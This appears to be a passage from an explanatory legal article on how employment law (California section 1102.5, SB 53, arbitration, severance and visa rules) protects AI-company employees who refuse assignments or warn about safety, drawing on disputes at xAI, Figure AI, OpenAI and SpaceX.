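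Refusing to sign a false letter to the government resembles the refusals judges have protected since *Petermann*. But the claims Romero describes allege retaliation under anti-discrimination laws, where the manager's complaint about unequal treatment matters more than his refusal. Timing may partly explain this. New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act covers refusals like this one, but its one-year deadline had passed long before he sued.

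The case also shows that a refusal may achieve little. If his account is right, someone else signed the disputed claims and the government received them anyway.

Robert Gruendel, who led product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in California in November 2025. According to CNBC, he alleged that Figure fired him days after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false. Like Kim, he sued over warnings he had given rather than work he had refused.

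### Unvested shares

Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares that "vest", meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying. Dismissal normally ends the vesting. Kim alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting, but the complaint does not give their number, value or schedule. Shares commonly vest over four years. On that schedule, someone dismissed after 17 months, as Kim was, would keep about a third of the grant.

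The rest could have been worth a lot. When Kim sued, SpaceX was preparing a public share offering expected to raise about $75 billion, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026).

Kim argues that xAI broke its duty of good faith under his contract. The ruling against the long-serving Bechtel employee in *Guz* makes that claim difficult. However, the court suggested an exception for an employer that uses dismissal as a pretext to avoid paying compensation already earned. Unvested shares are not clearly earned, since the employee gets them only by staying.

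He has a better chance of recovering the shares' value as damages for retaliation. A jury would have to estimate how long he would have stayed and what the shares would have been worth. A company that can dismiss staff at will can argue that he might not have kept his job much longer anyway.

### Work visas

An engineer on an H-1B visa, a common work visa in the technology industry, generally has at most 60 days after her job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Even a fast lawsuit takes longer. She may also lose the company's support for her application for permanent residence. A judge who awards damages for lost pay cannot restore her right to stay.

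Some researchers depend less on their employer because they can get a "national interest waiver", which was at issue in the Meta dispute. The government grants it to applicants whose work is important to the country, so they don't need the usual job offer. These researchers have more freedom to refuse an assignment, although the Meta dispute shows that the company's lawyers may organize the petition and its managers may write the supporting letters.

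### Agreements to stay silent

Vox reported in May 2024 on OpenAI's exit agreement, which William Saunders later described to the Senate. Departing employees who signed it promised never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing even their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

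After the report, OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested shares and would not. It removed the promise from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise in return. This took away a serious threat to people who resign or lose their jobs over a refusal, but it did not change what happens to unvested shares.

Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for an agreement not to sue. An employee who has just lost her salary must then choose between taking the money now and pursuing a claim she might lose. She can usually sign away her own claim for damages, but not her right to report a violation to the authorities.

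Confidentiality rules can also make a claim harder to prove. Kim says that xAI took his laptop and cut off his access as soon as Ba fired him. An employee who copies internal test results beforehand may breach her contract and give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. It is safer to send an objection through official channels, where the company has to keep a record, and to ask for the documents during the lawsuit.

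### Private arbitration

Many employment contracts require staff to take disputes to a private arbitrator. An arbitrator can award the same damages as a court and may decide sooner, and in California the employer must usually pay most of the cost. But the employee gives up a jury and nearly all chance of an appeal, and the public may never learn what happened. Without published decisions, other employees can't find out which refusals the law protects.

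Federal law makes an exception to arbitration clauses for disputes about sexual harassment. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let eight former SpaceX employees stay in court under that exception, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*. The employees say SpaceX fired them for complaining about Musk's sexually charged posts. Holland (2026) reports in *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses* that the judges split 2–1.

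An engineer who refuses to release a dangerous model has no such exception. If she also reported that the company was defrauding its shareholders, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would let her take that claim to court even if she had signed an arbitration agreement. Kim's complaint does not mention an arbitration agreement, so it is unclear whether xAI could move his case to arbitration.

### What a winning employee can recover

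Kim is asking for lost pay and benefits, compensation for emotional distress, punitive damages and legal fees, but does not specifically ask for his job back. The chance of recovering fees from the employer under section 1102.5 makes it easier to find a lawyer who will wait for payment, but only if the case looks strong. An employee whose refusal rests on a debatable reading of a safety framework may have to pay the lawyer as the case goes along.

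The statute's $10,000 civil penalty is less than 0.002 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The Institute for Law & AI thinks such a fine will not deter these companies, but that a lawsuit for damages might. Punitive damages are the most likely to deter them, because a jury can take the company's wealth into account. To win punitive damages, the employee must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence.

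A temporary injunction could be worth more than any of this, since an employee who keeps her job also keeps her visa and continues to earn her shares. SB 53's injunctions do not cover refusals, but sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 provide injunctions for claims under section 1102.5, including refusals. An engineer dismissed for refusing to skip a promised test could ask a judge to reinstate her while the case continues. The judge would apply the same standard as under SB 53 and look closely at whether the order to skip the test was illegal. A researcher who refused to work on a lawful training run could not use these sections.

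### Finding another job

The best protection for many AI researchers may be that other companies want to hire them. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are rare, but they suggest how much a company can lose by dismissing a leading researcher. A content moderator or a junior tester has much less leverage.

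Kim found prominent work within nine months. Claims Journal reports that shortly before he sued, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, announced that it had made him its president. Such a job can keep a career going without replacing the shares. It also tends to reduce what a court will award, because an employee normally cannot recover pay that a new job has replaced.

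A reputation for refusing work could still put off other AI companies, which are few and often know one another's staff. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for protected refusals or reports in a previous job. That helps someone whose new employer learns of her past refusals or reports after hiring her. Whether it helps an applicant who never gets an interview is less clear, and she would struggle to prove why the company rejected her.

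Refusing an assignment can also put a relative's job at risk. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 does not protect relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 does forbid retaliation against an employee because a family member did something the section protects. If a company dismisses a researcher and her husband after she refuses an unlawful order, he may have a claim of his own, but he probably has none if the work she refused was dangerous but lawful.
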